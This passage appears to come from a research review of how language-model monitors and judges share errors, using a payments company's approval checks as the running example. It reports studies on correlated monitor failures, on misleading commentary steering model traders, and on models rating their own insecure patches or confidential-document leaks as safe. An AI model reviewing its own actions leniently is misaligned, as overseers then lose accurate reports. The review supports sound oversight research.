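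Hedden and Raghavan's most useful proposal is to pool several algorithms into one. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a single system that averaged every firm's estimates chose the best people. Firms with separate estimates did almost as well, and firms that all used one ordinary estimate did worst. The averaging system is a monoculture because every firm follows the same ranking, but it includes all the variety of the firms' separate estimates, which someone still has to pay for. For the payments company, this supports running different monitors on one platform rather than using one model for all three jobs.

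The objection they find perhaps the most compelling is that a monoculture may stop learning. They simulate people who choose between two options and see results only for the option they pick. If an unlucky start makes the better option look bad, people who share all their information may never try it again. Between them, separate groups that each have their own information identify the better option more often. A triage model can get stuck in the same way. If it clears every payment to familiar suppliers and nobody investigates them, the company's records will seem to show that familiar suppliers are safe. A little random choice can prevent this, so the company could have people investigate a random sample of the payments the model clears.

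### Too much sameness or too much variety

Researchers fear that all models will decide alike, but also that equally accurate models may disagree so often that a person's fate depends on which one an organization uses, a problem they call multiplicity. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested for both by running 50 language models, from small open-source ones to leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks with four variations of the prompt. The results fell between these extremes. The models resembled each other, but they rarely all failed the same person. Changing the prompt also made a single model's predictions vary somewhat.

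This is reassuring for an applicant who can approach many organizations that use different models, but less so for a company that uses one model at three stages, where a bad payment has to get past only that model rather than 50. Using different prompts for triage and summarizing may make the errors at those stages slightly less alike, but it also weakens the claim that one model guarantees one standard.

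How much monoculture a study finds can also depend on how much agreement the researchers expect by chance and on which models and questions they include, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows. Eckhardt and Lee's work on separately written programs suggests one reason, which is that hard cases make even unrelated systems fail together. If two similar models miss the same case, the harm to the payments company is the same whatever the reason, but replacing one of them will not help much if the case is hard for every model.

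### Traders that read the same commentary

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied language models as traders. Their first experiment gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario. They then removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the price gap and so pushed the price toward the true value, and measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

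These remainders were more alike in pairs of more capable models, whether capability was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by a ranking based on users' preferences. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference (p = 0.28 and 0.39). Averaging across many such models could not reduce the variance of the remainder below about 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. This floor implies a correlation of nearly 0.5 and an effective number of at most about two independent models.

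The finding about companies is weak evidence that changing supplier does not help. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so whichever seven took part, only three of the 21 possible pairs shared a developer, and the study could easily have missed a real effect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did find more shared mistakes among models from the same company. The remainders are also not necessarily mistakes, because two models that both react sensibly to an analyst's view will look alike on this measure.

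The second experiment put models into a simulated market for a single asset, whose true value began at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. Ross and colleagues mixed one model at a time with traders that bought and sold at random, and measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value. The error shrank as the share of language models among the traders grew. When all the traders were language models, the error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously when the price differed from the true value.

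In the third experiment, every trader also read eight pieces of market commentary in each round. Mixed, generic commentary did no harm. In the other version, all eight pieces said the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told traders to use a lower figure. The tracking error then rose with the share of language models. With no random traders left, it was five to seven times the random traders' level. Every order moved the price in the right direction with the generic commentary, but with the misleading commentary only 68 percent of Gemini's orders, 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's did.

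Ross and colleagues reason that mixing models from different developers would remove only the errors from shared training, not those from shared information. They did not test this, because each simulated market contained only one kind of language model. They also ran each condition of the third experiment only three times.

A market differs from oversight in ways that affect the result. Traders' orders add up to a price, which influences the next round of orders, so errors can build on each other. Monitors give verdicts on separate cases, and a single monitor may be able to block a payment whatever the others conclude. The random traders have no counterpart in a company's approval process, so "five to seven times" is not an estimate of how many more bad payments would get through. The experiment also doesn't distinguish between models that believed the commentary and models that simply followed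 its instructions.

It does show that identical models can go from helpful to harmful when only the text they all read changes. The traders still had a fairly accurate estimate of the asset's value, but they discounted it because the commentary called it wrong. A monitor with access to both the invoice and the supplier register could make the same mistake if the forged invoice came with a note saying that the supplier had changed banks and the register was out of date. The note would not affect a fixed rule that compares the two account numbers.

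## How often different models make the same mistakes

A company that adds a second model to its checks needs to know how often the two will miss the same payments. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions and short judgments about text, because these have answer keys and many models have answered them. In nearly every test, models share far more errors than they would by chance. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether using a different supplier or a better model reduces the overlap.

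### Three measures of shared error

The simplest measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. If a question has k options and the models picked among the wrong ones at random, they would agree 1/(k − 1) of the time, which is 33 percent with four options and 11 percent with ten. The measure does not show how often both models fail on the same question. It is also useless for monitors that can only approve or block, because two monitors that let a bad payment through have always given the same wrong answer.

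The error correlation φ is 0 if two models' errors coincide only by chance, and it does not depend on which wrong answer each model gives. It can reach 1 only if both models have the same error rate. If one monitor misses 10 percent of bad payments and another misses 1 percent, φ cannot exceed about 0.30, even when the worse monitor misses every bad payment that the better one misses.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent but just as accurate:

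CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, uses the probability that each model gives to each option. For every question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products, then average the result over all questions. This is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random according to its own probabilities. The chance agreement is

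c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × (average of 1/(k − 1))

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong answer.

Suppose two models each choose one answer per four-option question, and each is right 70 percent of the time. By chance, both would be right on 49 percent of questions and both would pick the same wrong answer on 3 percent, so c_exp is 0.52. If they actually agree on 76 percent, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. Independent models score 0, and models that agree less often than expected by chance score below 0.

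CAPA and φ are equal for two monitors that simply approve or block and have equal error rates. For example, if two such monitors each miss 10 percent of bad payments and have a φ of 0.39, they give the same verdict on 89 percent of those payments. They would agree on 82 percent by chance, so their CAPA is (0.89 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), which is also 0.39.

### Hundreds of models on exam questions

Kim and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses data from two public leaderboards. On Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. On the leaderboard run by the software company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

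When two models on Helm were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. On Hugging Face the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than by chance.

Two models can easily choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Someone who does not know the capital of Australia is more likely to say Sydney than Perth. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, and that more accurate models may prefer the ones that are nearly right.

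Two versions of Meta's Llama gave the same wrong answer to 97 percent of the questions they both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one was built on the other's text model. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 matched on 99.87 percent of their shared errors, and they were both wrong on about 22 percent of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that these two models were related. A company that used both as monitors would in effect have had only one on questions like these.

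### How many independent votes a panel contains

Tests in which models act as judges are somewhat closer to oversight than exams are. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge pairs of sentences, and their average φ was 0.39. The answer key for each of the 1,000 items was the most common answer among 100 people.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. Kohli also simulated judges who had the same error patterns but voted independently, allowing for differences in item difficulty. Their majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time. The effective number of monitors was 2.18.

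All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The judges gave a unanimous answer on 319 items, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of this quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) ran the same kind of test with 32 newer models from ten providers, among them GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On the task that Kohli used, the 32 judges were worth 1.97 independent votes, and on two related tasks they were worth 2.23 and 2.00. All 32 were wrong on 38 items in the first task, and on eight and four items in the related tasks. A different set of 32 models, which judged whether online comments were toxic, was worth 1.68 independent votes.

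These figures treat each answer as right or wrong. Li and colleagues also found that the panel estimated the spread of human opinion on each item as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people would on the three sentence tasks. The panel was equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people on a measure of how varied the judges' departures from human opinion were. The right-or-wrong figures are the relevant ones for a company that must either approve or block a payment.

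*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from a panel of 21 judges at Amazon, made up of seven models with three different prompts each. The judges examined 12,726 products. They read each product's description and decided whether it supported, contradicted or left open a stated fact, such as the color or material.

| Panel | Judges | Average φ | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
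|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Li and colleagues, same task | 32 | 0.49 | 1.97 | 68.6% | 72.0% |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 95.2% | 92.1% |

The Amazon judges' errors were almost as closely correlated as those of Kohli's judges, yet their panel beat its best member by three points. Part of that lead may come from how the correct labels were chosen. Software generated each product description with a label, and the researchers accepted that label without review if the panel's majority agreed with it. This happened in 89 percent of cases, and any judge who disagreed with the panel in those cases counted as wrong. From an audit of 400 of them, the researchers estimate that about 2 percent of all final labels are wrong. Correcting those labels could erase the panel's lead, but only if the best single judge answered roughly three-quarters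 of the mislabeled cases correctly.

Of these tasks, the Amazon one is the most like checking an invoice, because the judges compare a claim with a document. Accepting a claim that the document does not support is the mistake that would matter most to the payments company, and it made up 235 of the panel's 630 errors. In one case a description of safety glasses praised their comfort, and the panel accepted that the frame type was "flexible fit". But nobody wrote the descriptions, exam questions or sentence pairs to fool the judges, as a fraudster would.

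### Changing the prompt, the model or the provider

A company that wants a second opinion can run the same model again, give it a different prompt, or buy another model. Running the same model again may achieve very little. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, without the passages they referred to. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time.

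Changing the prompt does more to reduce shared mistakes, and changing the model does more still. In the Amazon test, φ averaged 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Each "family" was one model with three prompts, so these figures compare changing the prompt with changing the model and do not cover different products from one supplier. If the payments company's monitors each miss 10 percent of bad payments, about 1.2 bad payments a day would get past both of two monitors at a φ of 0.53, and about 0.8 at a φ of 0.34. With three judges, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 89.9 percent for one model with three prompts.

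The case for choosing a second model from a different provider is less clear. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues estimated that sharing a provider raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, and that sharing a basic architecture raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face. When 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, the effect of a shared provider was not statistically significant.

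In Kohli's panel, the two pairs of judges that shared a provider had a φ of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for the other pairs. Two pairs are too few to show whether sharing a provider matters, but the three most closely correlated pairs each combined judges from different providers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Li and colleagues compared random nine-judge panels with panels limited to one judge per provider. The limit raised their measure of diversity by about 2 percent on two tasks and not at all on the third. Among the language models that Ross and colleagues tested as traders, a shared developer made no significant difference.

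A different provider therefore probably helps a little on average, but pairs of models differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro's φ was 0.60 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 0.16 with Llama 4 Scout. If those values held for payments, and each monitor missed 10 percent of the bad ones, the first pair would let through about 1.3 bad payments a day and the second about 0.5. The company could not tell this from the suppliers' names, so it would have to run both models on its own past cases and count the bad payments that both missed.

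For each of four tasks, Li and colleagues started with panels of the five and the seven most accurate models and tried every way of replacing one or two members. In all eight cases, they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and 25 to 56 percent more diverse. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. The swaps helped because the strong models had been duplicating one another's errors. On one task, the five-member panel improved when Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, ranked 30th and last of the 32 models, replaced the models ranked first and fourth.

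But the researchers chose and tested these panels on the same 1,000 items, where a gain of 0.1 points is a single item. They had thousands of candidate panels to choose from, so some of the improvement in accuracy is probably luck. In a related search, Li and colleagues chose panels on half the items and measured them on the other half. Diversity still rose clearly on two tasks but hardly at all on the third. Kohli found a similar effect without any search. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the nine judges raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

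### Whether better models err more alike

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On Helm, when a typical pair of models from different companies both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The paper's estimates imply that this rises to about 74 percent when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added only 5 points, less than having the same provider did.

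Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion with CAPA. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. On both sets of questions, CAPA was higher in the more accurate bands. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind companies use as monitors.

Both studies used models that are now out of date, but the judge panels suggest that the trend has continued. Kohli used the same three sentence tasks as Li and colleagues. The effective numbers imply an average φ of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48 for Li and colleagues' 32 newer judges, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for Kohli's nine. Some providers had several models in the larger panel, but only 42 of its 496 pairs came from the same provider. Even if the models in each of those pairs had made identical errors,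 the remaining pairs would still average 0.44, 0.38 and 0.44.

The newer judges were not more accurate by the human answer key, however. On the first task they averaged 66 percent accuracy, and Kohli's judges averaged 68 percent. This comparison therefore shows that newer models disagree with the majority of people on more of the same items, but not that accuracy makes errors more alike. The greater overlap could arise because developers train newer models on similar data and in similar ways.

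*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common sense, appears to show the opposite. It compared the failures of 12 recent models. The five most similar pairs all came from a group of weaker models that anyone can run, such as DeepSeek V4 and MiniMax M2.7. Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. But the comparison measures only how often both models fail, and two weak models will often fail together by chance. A measure that corrects for accuracy might give a different ranking.

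Even if better models make more similar mistakes, a company should not choose worse ones for variety. Two monitors that each miss 1 percent of bad payments together miss only 0.6 percent, even if their errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.6. Two independent monitors that each miss 10 percent together miss 1 percent. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés, employers hired the best applicants when they used recent models from five companies, although these models made more similar errors than models picked at random.

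### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Models can get the same questions wrong because those questions are hard for all of them, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) assumes this. Among its four models, the correlation between which questions each answered correctly was 0.40 to 0.52, about as high as in the judge panels. The paper gives this as a reason to measure a question's difficulty by the other models' success rate on it. Kohli treats a similar number as evidence that the models share blind spots.

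Kohli tried to separate the two explanations by using disagreement among the 100 people as a sign of difficulty. Shuffling each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which removes any other link between judges, reduced the average φ from 0.39 to 0.06. Differences in difficulty also accounted for only 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Dividing the items more finely, into ten levels, raised this to 14 percent, and on the other datasets difficulty explained up to about a third of the gap. Goel and colleagues likewise found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

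An item that people find easy can still be hard for every model. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested current models on questions about terms whose definitions the researchers had removed. They scored each question by how strongly a small model favored the correct answer over the alternatives, then paired questions that a larger model had missed with questions it had answered correctly. The small model favored the correct answer less strongly on the missed question in 81 percent of pairs for GPT-6 Astra and 85 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

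The score also predicted errors on terms with their ordinary meanings, so the researchers interpret it as a measure of general difficulty. But a language model produced the score, so it could equally reflect weaknesses that language models share. The payments company could not use such a score to identify risky payments in advance, because calculating it requires the correct answer.

Joint failures are also common when models have to gather evidence. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a difficult web-search test, compared five model runs, and all five failed on the same 244 of 423 questions (58 percent). But a very hard test produces many joint failures by chance. Five models failing independently would match this figure if each failed on about 90 percent of the questions.

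Some apparent shared mistakes come from problems with the answer key. Bradley examined 37 models on more than 12,000 exam questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. On six of those, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. On most of the 160 questions, though, the models' wrong answers were more divided, and Bradley considers the key usually right.

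A related problem with the sentence tasks is that people often disagree about the answers. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, fewer than half of the 100 people had chosen the official answer. The judges' errors on such items may only be minority opinions. Kohli therefore also tested the nine judges on choosing the better of two responses to a prompt, a task with fixed answers. The panel was right 93 percent of the time, but φ was 0.44, higher than on the sentence task, so disputed answers cannot be the main reason for the overlap.

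### Judges that favor similar models

Shared errors also distort one model's evaluation of another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions. The 39 models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave an objective measure of their accuracy and let the researchers calculate CAPA for each judge-model pair.

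Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because the judges tended to resemble the more accurate models. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained significant for all nine. One judge, the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, marked as correct 71 percent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model scored only 41 percent on the multiple-choice questions and Llama scored 51 percent.

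Kim and colleagues show how this can happen without any preference for a familiar style. They used one model as the judge, treating its multiple-choice answers as the key for marking other models. The judge gave credit to models that made the same mistakes it did, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

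A company choosing a second AI monitor might easily ask its existing model to grade the candidates. The grades will favor candidates that make the same mistakes as the existing model, and those candidates would add the least. The company needs to test candidates on past payments whose outcomes it has established without relying on that model.

### Forecasting errors and the people who might copy them

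In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models work like a single forecaster with some noise.

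That conclusion is too strong because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every model's error on a question therefore includes the same outcome. If one forecaster answered 30 percent to every question and another answered 60 percent, their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1, although neither forecast contains any information. The résumé ratings in Kim and colleagues' study, where errors had a correlation of about 0.65, have a milder form of the same problem because the researchers subtracted the same human rating from every model's score for a given résumé.

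Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research on human crowds. A comparison with human forecasters' errors on the same 568 questions would have been fairer. The models did share one clear bias: they overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Spiro also tested whether such errors had spread to people, by comparing the Metaculus community's forecasts before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 on 179 questions that were open in both periods. The forecasts had moved toward the models' (r = 0.20), but also toward the true outcomes. After Spiro adjusted for the shift toward the outcomes, people had closed only about 2 percent of the gap between their earlier forecasts and the models', which was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The data are compatible with anything from a 3 percent move away from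 the models to a 7 percent move toward them. If the true effect was 2 percent, a study of this size had only a 23 percent chance of detecting it.

People and models may make the same errors even when neither sees the other's answers. On questions from before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus community overestimated the chance of events in largely the same subject areas as the models did (r = 0.87), and Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The correlation rests on only five subject areas and disappeared in later questions, though the change was not statistically significant. If Spiro is right, a human reviewer who has never seen the model's verdict could still make some of the same mistakes.

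Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters, and the average squared error of their combined forecasts was about half that of the best model. They had much less reason to defer to a model than a clerk who sees only the model's summary of a payment.

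## What happens when a model reviews its own work

Many organizations let the model that did a task also check the result. For example, coding agents review their own changes before asking to merge them. The payments company could do the same by asking its payment agent, right after it proposes a payment, whether the payment is safe.

A reviewer can be close to the worker in three ways, and each leaves different errors in common.

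| Reviewer | What it shares with the worker | Errors likely to recur |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | Training, documents, earlier reasoning and the decision itself | Gaps in knowledge, wrong assumptions from earlier steps, leniency toward its own decision |
| Same model, fresh conversation | Training, and any documents the company passes on | Gaps in knowledge, a preference for familiar wording |
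| Different model, same family | Much of the training data and methods | Some of the same gaps and preferences |

Suppose the payment agent remarks early on that the supplier on the forged invoice is well known, then spends ten steps matching amounts and dates. If the model reviews its work in the same conversation, it starts from that remark. A fresh conversation does not contain the remark, but the same model still cannot supply knowledge it lacks. A sibling model may have that knowledge, though it probably trained on much of the same text.

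### One action judged in different places

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Self-Attribution Bias* by asking ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions that appeared in different parts of a conversation. In the baseline, the action came in a user's message in a fresh conversation. In the "previous turn" format, it was in the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

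Two of the four main datasets concerned code. In the first, models wrote patches for real problems in open-source software, and the projects' tests showed which patches worked. In the second, the researchers planted comments in the code that encouraged insecure changes, and kept only the patches in which the model complied. The other two datasets concerned computer use. One had 200 prepared scenarios, such as phishing emails and fake support messages, and the other put an AI assistant in a simulated company where it could leak confidential documents by email.

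For code correctness, Khullar and colleagues report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests is rated higher than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ratings score 1 and random ones score 0.5.

The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means that when a working patch was paired with a failing one, the ratings ranked the failing patch above the working one in about 1, 8 and 11 pairs in 100, respectively. Ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of working ones. If all ratings had risen equally, a company could have corrected for it by raising the pass mark. The detailed comparison uses patches by GPT-5, so the drop may be larger or smaller for other models.

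The models also recommended whether to approve the insecure patches. In one setting, self-attribution made them five times as likely to recommend approval. If the same ratio held for payments, a monitor that misses 2 percent of bad payments in a fresh conversation would miss 10 percent when it reviewed its own proposals. It would let through two bad payments a day instead of one every two and a half days.

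Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of a confidential document as a 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but as a 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Every model showed a bias toward its own work on some tasks but not all. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in an agent's long working session remains unknown.

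Developers have practical reasons to ask for a review in the same conversation anyway. A follow-up question is easy to add, and it costs less because the model can reuse computation from earlier turns.

### Naming the author, and longer reasoning

Khullar and colleagues found that models rated insecure patches as much less risky when the patches appeared in the conversation as the models' own earlier work. They also tested models in fresh conversations, telling them that they had written a patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about the author. A given model's average risk ratings for the same patches typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. This suggests that believing it wrote a patch is not enough to make a model much more lenient.

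*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that telling models who had produced a piece of work affected the scores they gave it. Ten models rated sets of story ingredients that they or other models had picked from a common list. Calling a set "your own selection" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 points on a 1-to-7 scale, regardless of who had actually picked it. In a second test with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by only 0.2 points on a 1-to-10 scale and lowered the feasibility score.

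The two results conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 is about 7 percent of the first scale's range, and half a point is 5 percent of the range in Khullar and colleagues' test. Stated authorship probably has a small effect, which is easier to detect where no right answer exists. Telling the model that somebody else did the work probably won't remove self-attribution bias on its own.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the harmfulness of code, and found that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias either.

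### Why tests on stored examples look too good

A company would normally test a reviewer on stored patches of known quality before relying on it. To imitate self-review, the company can insert each patch into the conversation as though the model had written it. Khullar and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4 reviewing GPT-5's patches, and the AUROC stayed at 0.99.

This result alone would lead a developer to conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a fresh conversation, and to set the pass mark accordingly. But in use, the model reviews work it has just produced, and the AUROC for GPT-5's ratings of its own patches was only 0.89 or 0.92. The stored examples don't reveal the problem because the bias is strongest when the reviewer produced the work itself. The wording of the follow-up question is unlikely to be the cause, since the same wording did little harm with another model's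 patches.

Stored examples can still reveal some of the bias. In the 200 prepared computer scenarios, ratings shifted even though none of the tested models had generated the actions. But to learn how well self-review will work, the payments company has to have its agent process past invoices from scratch and review its own proposals in the format planned for daily use, then compare the agent's verdicts with what later turned out to be true.

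### Earlier findings on self-preference

Researchers had already studied a related bias called self-preference, in which a judge rates its own text above equally good text from other sources. This can occur in a new conversation with no indication of who wrote each text. Self-attribution bias instead concerns how a judge rates the same action in different positions.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. The models favored their own summaries over those by other models and by people. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognize their own summaries better, the models' self-preference increased along with their accuracy, which suggested that models prefer their own text because they recognize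 it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' verdicts with human verdicts on the same pairs of chatbot answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5 percent of the time. When people preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5 percent of the time. This 52-point difference was the largest among the eight models tested, and several showed almost no difference or undervalued their own answers. Wataoka and colleagues proposed familiarity as the cause, because most of the models they could test for it gave higher marks to text they could easily predict, whether or not they had written it. They could not check this for GPT-4 because its developer did not release the necessary probabilities.

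*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used expert human ratings of more than 5,000 answers to separate bias from real differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still overrated their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own family. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The biases were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, but large enough to change the order of closely matched models.

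Later work cut the estimates of self-preference much further. A judge that answered a question wrongly may find the question hard, and so vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and measured how much less often the judge chose it (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*). Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

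The result reversed for the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had studied. GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than an equally inferior one by another model. But some of the bias was real, since Llama 3.3 70B still favored its own wrong answers by 23 points on a set of exam questions. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) had likewise found that much of capable models' self-preference was justified because their answers were better, and that harmful self-preference appeared mainly on tasks where the judge itself had performed badly.

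Chae and colleagues' test without labels also supports the correction. After they accounted for the quality of each selection and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, average self-preference fell to zero. Differences in strictness can matter more than self-preference. When three AI agents reviewed research papers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), the strictest and most lenient were 2.8 points apart on average, which outweighed any favoritism toward their own papers.

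Newer models still show self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than the other judges did, but the size of the effect varied ninefold.

### What a fresh conversation changes

A fresh conversation removes the earlier reasoning and the appearance that the model is judging its own action. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest this can matter a great deal, since the same model could tell good patches from bad ones in a fresh conversation but did worse in the original one. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) similarly found that models often corrected an error when it came from outside but left the identical error in their own output. They corrected more of their own errors when the researchers made them continue with a word such as "But" or "However", so they evidently had the necessary knowledge.

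Reviewing in a fresh conversation does not always help. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text by Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same model look for them. The score combined the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that matched one. Reviews in a fresh conversation scored 28.6 percent and single reviews in the original conversation scored 27.1 percent, which is not a significant difference. Only a second review in the original conversation was clearly worse, at 21.7 percent. The experiment is small, and Song had to discard one set of reviews because its records were unreliable. As with stored examples, the model had not made the planted errors while doing the task, so self-attribution bias may have had little effect.

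Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared which problems the reviews found. Reviews in the fresh and original conversations shared 60 percent of their findings, no less than the 52 percent that two fresh reviews shared. Fresh reviews by Claude and reviews by other companies' models shared only 37 to 46 percent. Starting a new conversation thus did little to change which problems Claude found, so a company that wants to find different problems needs a different reviewer.

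Code tests show the same limit. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 116 programming problems, then had each model review its own drafts in a separate step without running the code. GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its 33 failing programs and broke six working ones, which raised its pass rate from 71.6 to 84.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired three of its ten failing programs and broke three working ones, so its pass rate stayed at 91.4 percent. Because the reviewer could rewrite the program, some of GPT-5.5's gain may come from a second attempt rather than from noticing a mistake.

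A model can favor its own work even when the question is objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to say that a failing program passed if GPT-5 had written it than if an unrelated model had. That ratio probably exaggerates the bias, because a strong model's few failures tend to be subtle and a weaker model's are easier to spot. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97 percent of the time overall, but a company that uses GPT-5 to check GPT-5's work will face those subtle failures. When the models judged whether simple instructions such as "no commas" had been followed, only two of the 12 clearly favored themselves.

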